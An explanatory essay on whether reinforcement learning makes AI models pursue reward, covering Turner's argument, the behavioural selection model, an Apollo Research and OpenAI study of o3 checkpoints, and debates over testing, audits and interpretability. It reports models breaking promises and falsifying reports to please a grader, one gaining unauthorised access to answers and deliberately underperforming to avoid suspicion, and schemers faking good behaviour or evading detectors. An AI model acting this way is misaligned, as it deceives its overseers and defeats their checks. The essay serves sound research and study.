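Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a method for maximising reward doesn't necessarily produce a model that pursues reward. In policy gradient training, the reward is a number that determines how the weights change, not something the model is given. The update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, and those may have nothing to do with reward.

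Turner imagines a person who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that were just active in the robot's network, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it has no particular urge to press it, because training hasn't strengthened any plans about buttons. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

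Training selects for high reward and, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their main aim.

He expects agents to mainly pursue things that accompanied reward in training, such as clean floors or finished code, and to care less about reward itself. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one.

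The argument covers policy gradient methods, which reinforce only what the agent has tried. Some other algorithms work out the value of distant outcomes and could direct an agent to a source of reward it had never visited. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, a participant cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This objection matters less for RLHF, which normally uses policy gradients.

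The robot example also fits language models less well because the robot knows nothing about reward when its training starts, whereas a language model has read about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning during pretraining. If the model considers what a grader will reward and then writes a high-scoring answer, training can strengthen that reasoning too. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how pretraining would affect his argument.

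### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a more general account that covers both habits and motives. It defines a cognitive pattern as any computation inside a model that influences the model's actions, whether as simple as closing an open bracket or as general as wanting reward. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen the pattern. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with.

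In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, and some of the tests are wrong. An agent that only wanted to write correct code would fail the wrong tests and lose reward. A reward-seeker could earn the maximum, and so could a schemer, which has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it. A patchwork of narrower motives and habits, which they call a kludge, could too if it happened to cover every kind of training task.

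These agents would behave very differently from one another after training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect reward-seekers to go on following whatever incentives they find, which makes them somewhat easier to control. Schemers would try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A kludge's behaviour would depend entirely on its parts, and might stay close to what developers saw in training.

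Strong optimisation can turn a small flaw in the grader into a large advantage for reward-seeking. Suppose that honesty controls the reporting agent's behaviour in 99% of tasks and reward-seeking in 1%, and that the grader wrongly rewards a false claim of success in one task out of a hundred. The average reward is then 0.99 points for honesty and 1 for reward-seeking. If training could change only the shares of the two patterns, with a KL penalty on that change, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of reward-seeking by $e^{0.01\beta}$. The share of reward-seeking would rise from 1% to 2.7% with $\beta = 100$, and to 99.6% with $\beta = 1000$.

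Real training usually stops far short of this. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward. The intended values may also start with an advantage, for example because a model specification has made them prominent. A model's existing values can also influence which answers it writes, and therefore which ones training can reinforce.

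Under the model, more varied training should favour general motives, such as reward-seeking or scheming, over habits. A habit may not apply in an unfamiliar training task, but an agent that asks what will score well can still do well. Training with a few fixed kinds of reward might leave a kludge in place. Turner's argument gives less reason to expect reward-seeking to grow, although he allowed that a broad set of tasks might reinforce it.

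Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that developers also test models and revise the training, which changes what gets selected. Mallen later added, in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), that this account leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, and that such reflection could be the dominant cause.

### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured whether reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning. They studied four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities, not on human preferences, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

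The team defined reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that described the grader's preferences. They avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote code in the user's style.

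A model may assume that users like whatever the grader likes, so each copy learned about two authorities with opposite preferences. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain feature and another authority preferred its opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's answers and a share $p_2$ of the second's, the gap in the grader's favour is the difference in log-odds:

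$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The features were harmless Python style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what each authority wanted and never showed an AI obeying, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of authority pair, feature (there were three) and direction. Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens, and the team gave them 14 coding tests.

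Averaged over the tests, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. It changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so training had not just made the model more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less consistent on two of the other main tests.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

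| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern. Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that its grade would depend on passing the tests, and broke the promise.

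To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The method also detected reward-seeking in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Learning to cheat raised the average difference in the grader's favour on one feature of style from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

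The evidence that the gap grew comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents and settings many times to get reliable results, so if another model showed no gap, the reason might be a poor set of documents. They also did not check extensively whether fine-tuning had changed the copies in other ways. Any differences in how believable the documents were can't easily explain why the gap grew, because every checkpoint was trained on the same ones.

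Within these limits, the results fit the behavioural selection model well. Changing the late checkpoint's beliefs about its grader changed its conduct more than a firm commitment to honesty or a fixed set of habits would explain. The results don't refute Turner's narrower claim, because a model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task still finishes the task. A hand-picked example comes closer to refuting it. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number but gave an even one after noticing hidden data that suggested a grader rewarded even numbers.

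### The dispute over reliability

Researchers disagree about how far good behaviour in today's models will carry over to more capable ones. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". But he argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem, in which people can check most of what models do and models that misbehave tend to reveal it in their written reasoning.

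Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because gathering resources and influence helps with almost all of them. Such training might produce an agent with long-term goals. If that agent behaved well in training only to protect those goals, it would still score well, so the reward would not correct them. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem of this kind at 20–25%. He wrote in late 2025 that developers had not yet encountered it in any meaningful way, so this part of his case is a forecast. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, describing current work as "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

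The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether models reveal their misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model's written reasoning revealed this. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Awareness of a grader isn't misconduct, but written reasoning evidently leaves out some of what a model takes into account.

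Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic. A chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained the idea with food. Humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty things, which led our ancestors to eat well. Once people could make biscuits and crisps, the same taste led them to eat badly. He expects an AI's helpfulness to fail similarly when the AI gains new options.

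Turner draws on the same fact about evolution and reaches a less alarming conclusion. The analogy supports the claim that selection for one thing can produce a desire for another, and the o3 checkpoints suggest that this can happen in AI training. But the analogy is little help in estimating how far the desire will be from what was selected for. Developers can look at what training has produced, add examples of new situations and try again, whereas evolution could not shape people's response to biscuits before biscuits existed.

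Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers no theory that data could refute. This is a serious problem for the claim about superhuman AI, because that claim is compatible with good behaviour in weaker models. Milder versions of the claim are easier to test. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for good conduct in conversations about health, its conduct also improved in unrelated fields, which suggests that training can instil something close to its target. But the model trained by Baines and colleagues mostly stopped following the charter after they changed 2% of their examples. How closely the result matches the aim therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the training.

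Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are the most optimistic. In *AI is easy to control*, they argue that developers have far more control over a neural network than anyone has over a person or an animal. Gradient-based training calculates how each weight affected an answer and adjusts all the weights directly, while parents and employers can only offer rewards and punishments from outside. In the comments on a critique of the essay, Belrose added that the argument should hold for very different kinds of AI, as long as developers train them this way.

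Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them. That is true, but gradient-based training works even if no one understands the weights. The weaker premise is that controlling behaviour in training also controls disposition. If honesty and reward-seeking lead to the same report, the reward can't favour one over the other, however precisely the algorithm adjusts the weights. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, also argued that competition between developers could lead to disaster even if the technical problem is easy to solve.

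Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, challenge one common reason for expecting schemers. According to the counting argument, training is likely to produce a schemer because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while an agent with good intentions needs fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope point out that, by similar reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. In one experiment, a network was trained to add using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits. Nearly every function that fits those 992 sums gives wrong answers to most of the others, yet the network generalised to sums it had not seen.

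This is a good objection to counting possible goals and treating them as equally likely, but it doesn't show that training will produce honesty rather than reward-seeking. The network learned addition because addition is a much more natural pattern than the alternatives, whereas "say what is true" and "say what scores well" are both simple patterns that a language model has already learned.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a true goal hidden behind its behaviour. They treat a goal as a summary of how a system tends to act, and think developers only need it to act well in all the situations it is likely to meet. This avoids a difficult philosophical question, but the o3 checkpoints behaved differently depending on what they believed. Anyone who takes this view therefore still has to ask which situations a model will meet after training and what it will believe in them.

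### Generalisation without room for mistakes

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers cases where an AI could successfully act against its developers and do catastrophic harm. Developers can't safely run a realistic test of how the AI would behave in such cases, because that would mean giving it the chance to do the harm. The AI has to behave well the first time, and developers have to rely on evidence from safer situations to predict whether it will. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

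Carlsmith breaks the task into four steps. Developers first make sure that the AI follows instructions in situations where it can't do serious harm, which requires accurate ways to judge whether it has followed them. They then rule out that the AI is faking, since one that was scheming would also follow instructions in those situations. Next, they study how its behaviour carries over between many safe situations, until they can predict how it will behave in a dangerous one. Finally, they instruct it not to take the harmful actions. Carlsmith thinks only the last step may be fairly straightforward, and he offers the list as a way to divide up the problem, not as a solution.

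The second step matters because it affects how far the other evidence can be relied on. An honest agent that fails in a new setting does so by accident, and researchers can look for similar accidents in safe settings. A schemer, however, would choose to fail when failure is hardest to foresee.

### How much precision is needed

The required precision depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can correct it. If a chat assistant uses the wrong tone in one conversation in a hundred, the user can ask again, and the developer can adjust the training in response to complaints. It hardly matters whether the model is friendly because it cares about users or because friendly answers score well, as long as it stays friendly.

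For an autonomous agent, even a failure rate of 1% may be far too high. Suppose a company gives an agent a million tasks, and 100 of them offer a chance to do serious harm. If the agent does serious harm in 1% of such tasks, the probability that it does so at least once is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. To bring that probability below 1%, the agent would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 such tasks.

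Demonstrating such a low rate takes many tests. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about $3/n$. A limit of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave will probably affect the others too.

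Not every trait of an agent has to be exactly right. On Carlsmith's account, the agent must reliably reject catastrophic actions, but it could have odd tastes or a fondness for goblins. Some unintended motives may also be harmless if developers can satisfy them easily. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which isn't an especially noble motive but rarely causes trouble when food is easy to get. Such motives become dangerous when an agent can best satisfy them by escaping its developers' control. By this reasoning, a reward-seeker that could easily earn high scores honestly would be safer than one that had to cheat for them.

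### The limits of tests, audits and interpretability

Behavioural tests show what a model does in the situations tested, and they can help distinguish dispositions if the designers choose situations in which those dispositions lead to different actions. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly promise a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should take the offer. A schemer would probably decline, because accepting might prevent its deployment, so declining the offer is no evidence against scheming.

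A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from usual. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Changing a model's beliefs by fine-tuning avoids some of the suspicion that it is being tested, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure that this will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs.

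If developers keep changing the training until a model passes their tests, they select for whatever makes models pass, which could be the intended disposition, a habit of behaving well in tests, or skill at recognising tests. Tests that never influence the training are better evidence, but developers who use them to decide which model to release are still selecting, to some extent, for models that pass.

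An audit is a broader search for problems that nobody has specified in advance. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included interpretability and searching the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. Audits can uncover a disposition that ordinary tests miss, but finding one planted objective doesn't show how often auditors would miss another. If an audit finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how good the auditors' access and methods were.

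Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to look for motives. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Reading the reasoning alone would therefore have missed some of these actions. The reasoning can also suggest a motive that doesn't match the model's final action.

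Interpretability researchers study a model's computation itself. Hubinger expects this to become more important because a more capable model may get better at acting well in tests without getting better at hiding its internal activity. Anthropic work cited by Højmark and colleagues already provides some causal evidence. The researchers found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished between training environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

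Such a result shows that the representation affects behaviour, but not what the model is trying to achieve. A model may think about its grader to work out honestly what a vague task requires, or to avoid detection while scheming. Researchers also have to know what to look for, and failing to find a representation of scheming doesn't prove that the model has none. If developers trained a model to lower the readings of a detector for grader representations, it might learn to represent graders in a form that the detector misses and still act on what it believes about them.
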